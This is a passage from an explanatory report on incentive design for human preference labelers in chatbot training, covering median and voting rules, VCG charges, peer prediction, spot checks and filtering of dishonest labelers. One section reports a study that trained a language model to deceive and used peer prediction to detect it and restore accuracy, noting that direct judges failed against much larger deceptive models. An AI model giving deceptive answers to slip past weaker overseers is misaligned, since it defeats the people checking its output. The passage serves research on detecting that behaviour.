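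Taking medians feature by feature can also produce a result that makes no sense. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe three people dividing a budget among three uses. Each person wants to spend all of it on a different use. For each use, two of the three people want to spend nothing, so every median is zero and the rule leaves the budget unspent.

*Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) summarises earlier proofs about choosing a point on a plane when each person wants it near their own favourite spot. They show that taking the median of each coordinate separately, sometimes with fixed extra reports added, is the only kind of rule under which no one can gain by lying, everyone is treated alike, and the chosen point doesn't jump when a report changes slightly.

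The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, gives a sensible result in the budget case, with a third for each use. Every labeler pulls on it with the same force, however far away their report is, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that no colluding minority can move it wherever they like. But labelers can still gain by changing the direction of their pull. In the worst case, there is no limit to how many times closer to their target a lie can bring the result than an honest report would. In large panels the gain is usually limited, and the limit is looser when opinions are more polarised along some dimensions than others. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious circle, because the best lie is a report closer to the main line of conflict, and if everyone tells it, the next round of reports looks even more polarised.

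### Voting on one choice at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask which rules would be strategyproof if the organiser could read each labeler's reported weights directly, without having to estimate them. They prove that every such rule works like a set of menus. The other labelers' reports determine which model behaviors are on your menu, and the rule gives you the one you like best. In the median example, the third labeler's menu is every number from 0.2 to 0.3, and an honest report of −0.4 gets them the best item on it, 0.2. Under the mean, their menu includes every number, so they could get −0.4, but an honest report gets them 0.03. It is difficult to find one model that is every labeler's favourite from their own menu, and the menu result doesn't show how.

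One family of rules does satisfy it, by using the exception for two candidates. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the model's work as a long series of choices between two answers, and hold a separate vote on each. The rule uses a labeler's reported weights to infer which answer they would choose, and counts that as their vote. The winner can be chosen by majority or by any other method under which extra support never hurts an answer. Since the rule counts only which answer a labeler prefers, labelers gain nothing by overstating how much they care, and a false vote can only help the answer they like less. This holds however the features are linked. In the example with five favourites, the balanced answer beats each of the others by four votes to one.

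A chatbot, however, composes its answer from countless possibilities rather than choosing between two, and a series of two-way votes doesn't determine which answer it gives. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take the majority verdict on each pair before fitting the reward model. In the idealised case, this ranks answers by how many of these contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Because the rule chooses among three or more answers and no single labeler dictates the result, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that a labeler can sometimes gain by lying.

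Random dictatorship, another rule in this family, draws a labeler at random for each choice and follows their vote. If labelers split 80 to 20, the model gives the popular answer 80% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give each labeler the same average welfare as a lottery over separate models for each labeler, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. The model's own randomness replaces the lottery. Ordinary pooled RLHF already resembles random dictatorship, except that it rewards labelers for exaggerating.

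The loss from random dictatorship, estimated from real people's choices in four datasets, is measured as a share of the best possible improvement over a model that chooses at random. The average margin is the average gap between the majority's and the minority's shares of the labelers.

| People chose between | Average margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Two patients who need a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
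| Two chatbot responses | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Two recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where people disagree more, because the rule picks the minority's preferred option more often. The chatbot figure is the most relevant here and comes from 2,387 labelers, while the food figure comes from only 19 people. In the trolley data, the researchers' model of individual preferences correctly predicted only about 60% of the choices left out of its training data, so some of the apparent disagreement may be noise.

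A 26% loss is a lot to accept to prevent lies that nobody has yet caught labelers telling. But the loss is measured against the best possible result, which a developer could achieve only by knowing everyone's true preferences, so it overstates what a developer would give up in practice. Majority voting on each choice should lose less than random dictatorship wherever the option the majority prefers also brings the larger total benefit.

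In theory, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the possible benefit. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' worst case, a small group has very strong preferences and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They didn't find this pattern in their four datasets. Preferences about holiday lets could follow it, if a few owners depend on the income and most residents find the visitors only mildly annoying.

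### Panels and coalitions

A strategyproof rule gives labelers no reason to lie, but it doesn't make the panel representative. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the labelers represent the population the model is meant to serve. That assumption can fail even if every report is honest, for example when one person labels under several accounts and is counted several times. Random dictatorship lets the organiser give labelers unequal chances of being drawn, which can correct for an unrepresentative panel. As Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge, unequal chances also give power to whoever sets them.

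These rules also don't prevent groups from working together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that taking the median of each feature separately loses the protection against groups that a median on a single line has. Labelers can trade votes, as in this example, where the model can set each of three features anywhere from −1 to 1.

| Labeler | Weight on helping owners | Weight on helping hoteliers | Weight on helping residents | Utility if all are honest | Utility after the trade |
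|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Hotelier | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Resident | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −5 |

If everyone is honest, each feature has one labeler for it and two against, so the model sets all three to −1. The owner and the hotelier then agree to each claim to like what helps the other. Their two features now win two to one, which leaves the resident worse off. Neither could have gained by lying alone. No money changes hands, and each report looks like it came from someone who happens to care about tourism.

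Bribes are also cheap under these rules, which guarantee only that honesty is never worse than lying. Often it is no better. When the other two reports are 0.2 and 0.3, the third labeler gets the same result from any report up to 0.2. In a large panel, most labelers are in this position most of the time, so they lose nothing by lying for a small fee or by clicking without reading the answers.

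## Can payments make honest reports worth more than steering?

Under strategyproof rules, labelers often lose nothing by lying, but payments could make honesty strictly more profitable. One way is to charge labelers for the harm their reports do to others. In theory, this works even for a labeler with a large outside stake, but the organiser has to put a price on every preference. Peer prediction, which bases pay on other labelers' reports, is much easier to run, but its usual guarantees assume that labelers have no outside stake.

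### Charging labelers for their influence

Economists call these charges Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed them for auctions and public projects. The organiser picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, then charges each participant the amount by which their report left everyone else worse off:

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(x^{*})$$

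Here $v_j(x)$ is the value participant $j$ reports for outcome $x$, and $x^{*}$ is the outcome the organiser picks. The first term is the most value the others could have had without participant $i$, and the second is the value they get from $x^{*}$.

In the example with one flat owner and one resident, the charges are as follows.

| | Winner | Value to owner | Owner pays | Owner keeps | Value to resident | Resident pays | Resident keeps |
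|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Owner lies | B | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both report honestly, the balanced answer A wins. The resident would have had A even without the owner, so the owner pays nothing. Without the resident, the owner would have had B, worth 0.75, instead of A, worth 0.5, so the resident pays the difference of 0.25. If the owner lies, B wins and the resident loses 0.5, so the owner pays 0.5. With these payments, the owner ends up with 0.25 by lying, compared with 0.5 by reporting honestly.

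This works for any number of participants. Each participant ends up with the total value to everyone, minus an amount that their own report can't change. Each therefore wants the outcome with the highest total, and reporting honestly leads the organiser to pick it. The organiser doesn't have to treat an outside stake separately, because it is part of the value that its owner reports.

The organiser has to keep the money. If the resident received the owner's 0.5 as compensation, the resident would have a reason to exaggerate the harm.

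### VCG charges in model training

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts these charges to a company that trains one language model for several client groups, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group submits its size and a reward model of its preferences. The company maximises the groups' total reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Ordinary VCG payments leave out that penalty, so Sun and colleagues include it when they calculate the other groups' total, both with and without the group being charged.

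The paper first proves that charges are necessary. Without them, a group that sees some value in every possible answer, but likes some more than others, can gain by understating the value of the answer it likes least, whatever the other groups report. With the charges, a group always does best by reporting both its preferences and its size honestly. For the common drift penalties, any other payment rule that makes honesty optimal can differ from these charges only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

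The result holds approximately when there are small errors. If the reward model used in training differs from the submitted one by at most $\varepsilon$ on any answer, a group of $w$ people can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting its preferences. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the gain is at most 0.1 per person.

Sun and colleagues tested the charges on Llama-2 7B, an older and fairly small model. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. The researchers tried two lies, overstating a group's size and exaggerating how much its preferences differed from the other group's. Both lies produced a model that the lying group liked better, but the extra charge outweighed the gain in every case. No real groups made decisions, and the researchers chose the best model from a small set of blends. The test therefore confirms what the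 proof had already shown, that the formula gives the right answer when a developer can find the best model exactly.

A developer has to train one extra model per group to find out how the other groups would have fared without it. If each labeler on a panel of 100 is treated as a group, that means 100 extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can reuse versions of the model saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but loses the strict guarantee. Alternatively, it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but sometimes means paying a group instead of charging it.

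### Why the charges don't suit hired labelers

Hired labelers expect to be paid. Since the organiser can add any fixed amount, it could pay them a wage and subtract the charge. But the honest resident in the example would then earn 0.25 less than the honest owner, only because the resident's report changed the outcome. To guarantee that nobody owes money, the wage has to cover the largest possible charge. Large panels would make this less of a problem, because one labeler usually has little effect on the result.

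A harder problem is that the organiser has to subtract money from preferences, but clicks don't measure preferences in dollars. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, clicks show how strongly someone prefers B relative to how inconsistently they choose. An owner who would pay $1,000 for a chatbot that favors B could produce the same labels as a resident who would pay $5. The organiser would have to ask labelers how much the model's behavior is worth to them in dollars, and few people could answer that.

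VCG payments would turn the panel into an auction. A hotel chain that stands to make a million dollars could honestly report that figure, pay for the residents' losses and get the chatbot it wants. That may be acceptable when clients share the cost of a model, which is the case Sun and colleagues had in mind, but it defeats the purpose of a representative panel, where each person is supposed to have an equal say. The payments also reward honesty about what people want, while labelers are asked which answer they think is fairer.

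Groups can also avoid the charges by working together. Suppose two owners and two residents value A at 0.5 each, while B is worth 0.75 to each owner and nothing to the residents. A should win by 2 to 1.5. Instead, both owners claim that B is worth 2 to them and A is worth nothing, so B wins by 4 to 1. Neither owner pays anything, because B would still have won by 2 to 1 if one of them had not taken part. One person with two accounts could do the same alone. Sun and colleagues cap the rewards a group can report, but groups also report their own size, and two groups could agree to exaggerate their sizes.

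### Paying labelers by their peers' answers

Peer prediction doesn't need dollar values or extra training runs. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the original method in 2005 for feedback that nobody can check, such as product reviews.

Paying labelers for agreeing with each other punishes honest minorities. Suppose one labeler in seven prefers B and the rest prefer A. Because people's opinions are related, a randomly chosen peer has a 40% chance of preferring B if the labeler does, but only a 10% chance if the labeler prefers A. A labeler who prefers B would then match a peer 40% of the time by saying so and 60% of the time by claiming to prefer A.

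Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, set out how the original method avoids this when there are two possible answers:

1. Each labeler reports A or B.
2. The organiser turns the report into a forecast of what a random peer will report. In the example, a report of B becomes a forecast of 40% for B, and a report of A becomes a forecast of 10%.
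3. The organiser compares the forecast with the peer's actual report and pays according to a proper scoring rule. This is a formula under which an accurate probability earns more on average than any other.

With a standard scoring rule, the Brier score, the average payments are as follows if the peers are honest.

| Labeler's real preference | Reports A | Reports B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 0.82 | 0.64 |
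| Prefers B | 0.34 | 0.52 |

Dissenters and labelers in the majority both do best by being honest. Dissenters still earn less, 0.52 against 0.82, so a platform that hired or promoted people by these scores would gradually lose its dissenters.

Peer prediction needs strong assumptions. The organiser must know how labelers' opinions are related, and the labelers must believe the same figures. Each labeler must expect the others to be honest and must care only about their own average payment. Labelers must also have an opinion to report, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the context. If several labelers respond to the same cue, such as neat formatting, their labels will match and they will earn the same payment as if they had shared a considered judgment.

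### When everyone gives the same answer

In the same example, all the labelers could agree to report A without reading anything. Each would then earn 0.98, compared with an average of about 0.78 if everyone were honest. No labeler would gain by deviating, because reporting B when all their peers report A earns only 0.68. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium, since the organiser learns nothing from the reports.

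Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite a proof that in the simplest case, with two labelers, one question and two possible answers, any payment rule that asks only for the answers and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. Kong and colleagues show that a carefully chosen scoring rule, with a small change to the method, can make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium if each payment depends on the reports of a larger group. This works only if one answer is more common than the other beforehand, because otherwise everyone reversing their answers would look exactly like everyone being honest. Preference labels often fail that condition, because organisers show the two responses in random order, which makes the answers "first" and "second" equally common.

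In the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, labelers report their own answer and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. The method rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. For example, someone who prefers B might expect 40% of the others to prefer it, but know that people who prefer A predict only 10%. They therefore expect B to be more common than predicted, which makes honesty attractive even for a minority.

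The organiser no longer needs to know in advance how opinions are related, although the labelers must still share the same background beliefs. Kong and colleagues note that the guarantee strictly holds only for an infinite number of participants. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that asking for predictions is practical, because people reason badly about probabilities. A labeler would also have to make these predictions for thousands of pairs.

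There is some evidence that the method works with real people. In a 2012 survey by Leslie John and colleagues, psychologists who answered under the Bayesian truth serum admitted to more questionable research practices than a control group did. They had only a mild reason to lie. The truth was embarrassing, but the survey was anonymous and they had little to gain from lying.

Multi-task scoring, which Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced in 2013, compares labelers across several questions. A labeler gains a point for agreeing with a peer on a pair of answers that both judged, and loses a point if their report on a second pair matches the peer's report on a third. Suppose honest labelers agree on a shared pair 70% of the time and on unrelated pairs 50% of the time, by chance. Honesty then earns an average of 0.2 points. Two labelers who always choose the first answer agree every time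 in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

When a question has two possible answers and labelers tend to agree, no other way of reporting earns more than honesty, and only reversing every answer earns as much. Shnayder and colleagues extend the idea to questions with more than two answers with a method called correlated agreement. It gives the point when two labelers report a pair of answers that occurs together more often than chance would predict, even if the answers differ. An organiser with enough questions can learn which pairs do so from the reports.

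Multi-task scoring assumes that the questions are interchangeable and that labelers can't tell which ones will earn the bonus. It also fails if labelers find something easier to agree on than quality. If they all choose the longer answer, for example, they agree on every shared pair and on half of the unrelated ones, which earns 0.5 points, more than twice what honest answers earn. If length is the obvious thing to look at, they may not need to discuss it.

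*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes paying people based on how their forecasts compare with a better-informed person's, rather than simply for matching each other. Participants take turns forecasting an outcome's probability, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the process has a fixed chance of ending. Most participants are paid according to how much closer they came to the final forecast than the person before them. If everyone repeats the same number, these payments are zero. The last few participants get a flat fee, because otherwise they could profit by misleading the person whose forecast determines their pay.

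That design assumes that a true answer exists and that each person has independent evidence about it. It could suit the question of whether holiday lets raise rents, but it doesn't fit the question of how a chatbot should sound.

### What an outside stake does to the bonus

All of these methods assume that labelers care only about the payment. Shnayder and colleagues say that peer prediction doesn't cover a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers, and the flat owner is in the same position.

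Suppose the organiser pays a bonus of $b$ whenever a label matches a peer's. If honest labels match 70% of the time and flipped labels match 30% of the time, an honest label earns $0.4b$ more on average. A business owner who supplies labels will lie if a false label brings in more than $0.4b$ in later business.

Suppose that 200 false labels out of 2,000, as in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, would bring the owner $2,000. Each false label would then be worth $10, and the bonus would have to exceed $25. An honest labeler would then collect $17.50 per label on average. The organiser doesn't know who owns flats, so it would have to offer everyone the same terms. It would spend $35,000 on the 2,000 labels to deter one person who stands to gain $2,000. Paying $12.50 for a match and fining labelers $12.50 for a mismatch would give the same incentive for $10,000, but honest labelers would be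 fined on three labels out of ten.

The advantage shrinks further if some of the peers are lying too. Suppose a share $c$ of them flip their labels. An honest label then matches with probability $0.7-0.4c$ and a flipped one with probability $0.3+0.4c$, so honesty is worth

$$(0.4-0.8c)\,b$$

more per label.

| Share of peers who flip | Advantage of honesty | Bonus needed to outweigh a $10 stake |
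|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40b | $25 |
| 10% | 0.32b | $31.25 |
| 25% | 0.20b | $50 |
| 40% | 0.08b | $125 |
| 50% | 0 | No bonus is enough |
| 60% | −0.08b | Any bonus rewards lying |

Real steering is likely to do damage sooner, because people with a common aim all choose the same side rather than flipping every label. Suppose a share $c$ of the peers always choose the answer that favors owners, and the honest labelers are evenly divided. A labeler who honestly prefers the other answer then matches with probability $0.7(1-c)$ by saying so, and with probability $0.3(1-c)+c$ by going along with the group. Honesty therefore earns $(0.4-1.4c)b$ more on average, an advantage that disappears when $c$ reaches about 29%. Above that share, such a labeler earns more by going along with the group, even with no stake in the outcome.

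Multi-task scoring could prevent this if the organiser recorded which side each answer favored and compared only questions about holiday lets. The group would then agree as often across different questions as on the same question, so the penalty would cancel the bonus. If the organiser shows the answers in random order and records only whether the labeler chose "first" or "second", the group's agreement looks like real information.

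### Results on adversaries and competing incentives

Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, prove a similar limit for correlated agreement. Participants contribute image classifiers trained on their own private data, and some of them are adversaries who can report anything. If the honest participants are as accurate as anyone could be, they still do best by being honest as long as adversaries make up less than half of the total.

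The limit on adversaries is lower if the honest labelers are less accurate. Two independent labelers who are each right about 82% of the time agree 70% of the time. If the honest labelers are this accurate, adversaries who always know the right answer and report the opposite can make up at most 39% of the group under Liu and Wei's condition. In the experiments, adversaries made up 30%. Scores generally fell as participants misreported more, but the scores fluctuated more on the harder of two sets of images, where participants were less accurate.

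This result protects only the honesty of people who respond to the payment. The adversaries keep lying, and their labels still go into the training data.

Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study people who do have an outside stake. Their example is a city that asks experts how likely a hurricane is and then decides how much to spend on flood barriers. One expert has ties to a construction company and another owns property that the barriers would spoil. The city pays the experts according to how accurate their forecasts prove. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the distortion in the city's spending is, in the worst case, at least

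$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\ell^2}{n}$$

where $\gamma$ is the total size of the outside stakes, $\beta$ the city's budget for payments, $\ell$ how strongly spending responds to the average forecast, and $n$ the number of experts. Doubling the budget halves the distortion, but no finite budget removes it. Wüthrich and colleagues also design a payment rule that comes close to this limit, by concentrating the money where the decision is most sensitive to a change in the forecasts.

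Under a proper scoring rule, shading a forecast by one percentage point costs only a hundredth as much as shading it by ten, but it still brings a tenth of the benefit from the city's decision. A small enough exaggeration is therefore always worthwhile, so some distortion remains.

A click is either honest or false, with nothing in between, so a large enough bonus can deter the owner completely in the matching example. But that example assumes that an honest label matches 70% of the time and a flipped one 30%. On a close question, the rates might be 52% and 48%. Honesty would then raise the expected bonus by only $0.04b$, and the organiser would need to offer more than $250 to outweigh a stake of $10. Bonuses are therefore weakest on questions that divide honest labelers, where a few false labels can also change the result.

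Adding experts reduces the distortion without a larger budget, because each one has less influence on the decision. Wüthrich and colleagues warn that this also leaves less money to reward each expert for careful work.

Bribes are easier to stop than personal stakes in their model. The construction company bribes each expert by promising a payment for every dollar the city spends on barriers, including dollars it would have spent anyway. If the budget for honest forecasts is large enough, any bribe costs the company more than it gains. A letting agency that asks for screenshots and pays a fixed fee per false click avoids this expense because it has to pay only for the labels it wants, at slightly more than $0.4b$ each.

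The city also has the advantage of eventually learning whether a hurricane came, whereas no later event will show an organiser of preference labels which answer about holiday lets was fairer. Wüthrich and colleagues say they know of no peer prediction model that handles incentives from outside the payment scheme.

### How people respond to peer prediction

Peer prediction made people less honest in the first controlled online experiment on how they play under it. For *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play children in a Halloween story. A group of children visit a house that gives out M&M's and gummy bears. One type of house gives M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and the children don't know which type they are visiting. A clown asks each child which candy they received and pays them according to what they and the others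 claim. The workers played 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of the others' earlier claims, but couldn't talk to each other.

In the first version, the three players earned the most when they all claimed M&M's, which paid $1.50 per round. If everyone had been honest, the average would have been $0.91. By the end, all three players claimed M&M's in about 46% of games, whatever they had received. All three were honest in at most 5% of games.

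The researchers then made agreeing on either candy equally profitable, hoping to make it harder for players to coordinate. In 36% of games, players settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common candy, and some said afterwards that they had done so deliberately.

Two further versions used four players and more complicated payments. In the first, players all making the same claim was no longer an equilibrium, and in the second, it paid much less than honesty. Both changes stopped players from all making the same claim, but no game ended with everyone being honest. More than half of the players in the first of these versions reported almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do.

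Gao and colleagues also paid 411 people a flat $0.90 per round. Two thirds were honest in every round, although nothing stopped them from lying. The researchers suggest that honesty was the easiest option, and that payments based on other people's claims prompted players to look for a better strategy.

The comparison has some limits. People on flat pay played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so they had no one to coordinate with. The instructions also made clear that players could claim either candy, and avoided words like "lying". Kong and colleagues add that a real organiser would encourage honesty, and that players only had to report a candy they had already seen, which takes no effort. Comparing two long answers takes work, which a labeler on flat pay may be tempted to skip.

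Other experiments have had mixed results. Shnayder and colleagues mention one in which uninformative reporting didn't seem to be a problem, but coordination was harder there because participants had many possible answers, while preference labels usually have two. The success of flat pay in the Halloween game is also weak evidence that it would prevent steering, because nobody in that game gained anything from a false claim once the pay was fixed.

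### Bonuses for high scores

Peer prediction usually guarantees only that honesty gives the highest average score. Many employers prefer to pay a bonus to anyone above a certain score, and honesty may then not be the best strategy. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the correlated agreement mechanism and two questions. An honest labeler sometimes gets the worst possible score, while one who gives the same answer twice never does. If the organiser pays everyone except those with the worst score, labelers do better by giving the same answer twice without reading the questions.

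Zhang and colleagues look for methods under which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any score threshold the organiser sets, a property they call stochastic dominance. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, however much they dislike risk.

A crude way to achieve it is to convert each labeler's score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Pay then depends heavily on luck and hardly reflects how careful a labeler was. A better method, enforced agreement, works when there are two possible answers. The organiser decides in advance how often each answer should count, for example 25 times each in 50 questions. If a labeler reports A 30 times, the organiser changes five of those reports, chosen at random, to B before counting matches with a peer. Labelers then gain nothing by overusing the popular answer.

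The researchers tested this in simulations based on real labels, including chemists' judgments of which compounds are suitable to make. They simulated 50 labelers who each answered 50 questions and whose effort depended on the pay. Enforced agreement with a bonus for high scores cost less than the alternatives for the same level of effort, especially when the target effort was high.

This would help an organiser deal with careless labelers. The guarantee holds however labelers value the score, but it assumes they value nothing else, so it doesn't cover the flat owner's interests.

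### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to train language models. The strategic party here is the model that answers the question, not a person who judges the answer. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model called the expert estimates how likely each answer is. An answer earns a high score if seeing it helps the expert predict what the other models said:

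$$\log P(\text{other answer} \mid \text{this answer}) - \log P(\text{other answer})$$

The idea is that a truthful, informative answer makes other answers easier to predict, including the mistakes that less informed models make.

Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then had four copies of a model of that size answer questions on mathematics, science, law and other subjects, with one copy instructed to deceive. For each question, they combined the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers into a preference pair. Training on 120,000 such pairs restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and nobody supplied the correct answers. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

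In a separate test of how well scores identify deceptive models, direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the judge's size.

Peer prediction suits this task better than it suits human labelers. The score is the model's entire training signal, so no outside stake competes with it. The questions also had correct answers, which the researchers used to measure the results, and three of the four copies had no instructions to deceive. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the best response when the other participants are honest, but they leave collusion largely to future research. For factual questions, their method could let a developer produce preference pairs without human labelers, who might have a stake in the answers. It doesn't offer a similar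 way to decide how a chatbot should treat questions on which honest people disagree.

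## How much do known answers, track records and filters help?

Peer prediction compares labelers with each other because it is designed for cases where nobody has the right answers. An organiser can usually get a few by paying experts or doing some of the labeling. With these trusted answers, the organiser can replace peer scoring, detect a dishonest majority and see which labelers deserve more influence. But this helps only on questions with trusted answers, and a patient labeler can answer those honestly and lie on the rest.

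### Checking a few labels

Dishonesty is better documented among people who judge each other than among people who label model outputs. Olckers and Walsh (2022), in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, describe employees who gave coworkers lower grades when competing for promotion, and entrepreneurs who favored friends and family when their reports helped decide who got a loan. One remedy they discuss is an audit, in which the organiser tries to detect and punish false reports.

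An organiser can spot-check labels and pay labelers more for passing. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*, asked how often an organiser has to check. In their main example, students grade each other's essays and teaching assistants regrade a few. One scheme pays students a fixed amount for every unchecked grade, and the other pays for unchecked grades by peer prediction. They prove that the peer-prediction scheme needs more checks, even though it also uses the other students' reports.

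The trouble, again, is that students can simply agree on something obvious, such as an essay's length. Under the fixed-payment scheme, the organiser needs to check a share of labels equal to

$$p = \frac{c}{y_{\text{careful}} - y_{\text{lazy}}}$$

where $c$ is the cost of reading carefully, and the two $y$ terms are what a careful and a lazy labeler earn on average in a check.

In the earlier example of multi-task scoring, at $1 per point, honest labels earned 20 cents on average and always choosing the longer answer earned 50 cents. Suppose careful reading takes 2 cents' worth of effort, and a check uses the same scoring with a trusted answer in place of a peer's. Careful labels still earn 20 cents in a check, but choosing the longer answer earns nothing. If unchecked labels earn fixed pay, the organiser has to check 10% of all labels to make careful reading worth the effort. If unchecked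 labels are scored against peers, the group does better by being honest than by choosing the longer answer only if the organiser checks at least 64%.

Gao and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the result holds for every peer prediction method they knew of that doesn't require advance knowledge of how opinions are related. Fixed pay with spot checks also makes careful reading the best choice whatever the other labelers do. However, the comparison counts only checks, not the money the organiser spends.

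It also leaves out what a labeler could gain from a false label outside the payment scheme. Suppose a false label is worth $10 to the flat owner, and an honest label matches the trusted answer 90% of the time and a flipped one 10%. If the organiser checks one label in ten, the bonus for passing a check must exceed $125, for an average cost of about $11.25 per honest label. Peer matching cost $17.50 for the same stake. Checking against trusted answers costs less because they are more accurate than a peer's, and the saving doesn't shrink when other labelers lie. Checking less often saves the experts' time but no money, because the bonus has to rise in proportion.

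The owner must also believe the organiser might check the questions they want to lie about. If all the trusted answers concern medicine and arithmetic, the owner can label those honestly and still favour holiday lets.

Asking labelers to explain their choices is a poor substitute for a trusted answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between chatbot responses and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and the explanations they wrote were similar in length and timing to those for their real choices. This suggests that a dishonest labeler should have no trouble writing a plausible explanation.

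### When most labelers are dishonest

Spot checks deter people who respond to payment. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, instead allow some labelers to behave in any way at all, including colluding with full knowledge of how the honest ones rate. The organiser wants to pick the best items from a large set, which might be example answers for training a chatbot. Their method works even if most labelers are dishonest:

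1. The organiser assigns items to labelers at random, and they rate each one between 0 and 1.
2. An algorithm estimates which items each labeler would put at the top, including items they never saw, by looking for patterns that many labelers share.
3. The organiser rates a random sample of items after the labelers have finished, and relies on the labelers whose estimated choices agree best with its own ratings.

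The reliable labelers roughly agree, so they form one large group. If they make up a fifth of the panel, the panel can hold at most five separate groups of that size, and a few trusted ratings can show which group to believe. Without those ratings, a dishonest group could copy the honest group's pattern but apply it to the wrong items, and nobody could tell the two apart.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of reliable labelers, $\beta$ the share of items the organiser wants to keep, and $\epsilon$ the loss in average quality it will accept. Leaving out constant factors, each labeler has to rate $1/(\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4)$ items and the organiser $\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)/(\beta\epsilon^2)$. For an organiser who wants the best half of the items and accepts a loss of 0.2, this gives:

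| Reliable labelers | Ratings per labeler | Ratings by the organiser |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 150 |
| 20% | 156,000 | 200 |
| 10% | 1,250,000 | 230 |

These figures stay the same as the panel grows, provided the number of items grows no faster than the panel. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the organiser's workload is close to the minimum possible, but that the labelers' workload is probably higher than necessary. The guarantee requires far too much work from each labeler to be practical, but it shows that the organiser's work need hardly increase as the panel gets worse.

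The method assumes that reliable labelers make independent errors and rank items roughly as the organiser would. It also protects only average quality. Suppose 5% of the selected answers are about holiday lets. A group that is right about everything else and completely wrong about lets would lower average quality by at most 0.05, well within the accepted loss of 0.2.

### Random assignment and extra accounts

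Random assignment stops labelers from casting all their votes on the items they care about. Suppose a letting agency controls ten accounts on a panel of 1,000, and five labelers judge each item. If labelers choose their own items, three of the agency's accounts can outvote the other two labelers on any item they like. If the organiser assigns items at random, the agency has a majority on about one item in 140,000. With 300 accounts, it would have a majority on 16% of items.

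This protects majority verdicts better than it protects a reward model that pools every label. The agency's ten accounts still supply about 1% of the labels on holiday lets, all biased in the same direction.

Olckers and Walsh describe a stricter approach, in which nobody's report can affect their own chance of winning. Here, that would mean keeping flat owners away from questions about lets. The organiser would have to know who owns flats, and the panel on those questions would no longer represent the town.

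All of these defences depend on the share of labelers who are dishonest, so extra accounts weaken them. With 100 reliable labelers and 100 dishonest ones, the reliable share in Steinhardt and colleagues' formula is 50%. If each dishonest labeler opens three more accounts, it falls to 20%, and the work for each honest labeler rises almost sixteenfold. An employer can check its staff's identities, but a chatbot company that learns from anonymous users has much less information to check.

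### Earning influence and spending it

Hao and Duan propose giving more influence to labelers who have been accurate in the past. In their main example, a navigation company asks drivers how likely it is that a road is congested. It trains a language model on the weighted average of their reports, and road sensors later reveal the truth. After each round, the company updates every labeler's weight:

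$$w_{t+1} = w_t\left(1-\alpha \cdot \text{average of } (\text{report}-\text{truth})^2\right)$$

Here the truth is 1 or 0, and $\alpha$ is now a small number that sets how heavily errors count. Every labeler starts with a weight of 1. Weights can only fall, but an accurate labeler's weight falls more slowly, so their share of the total grows.

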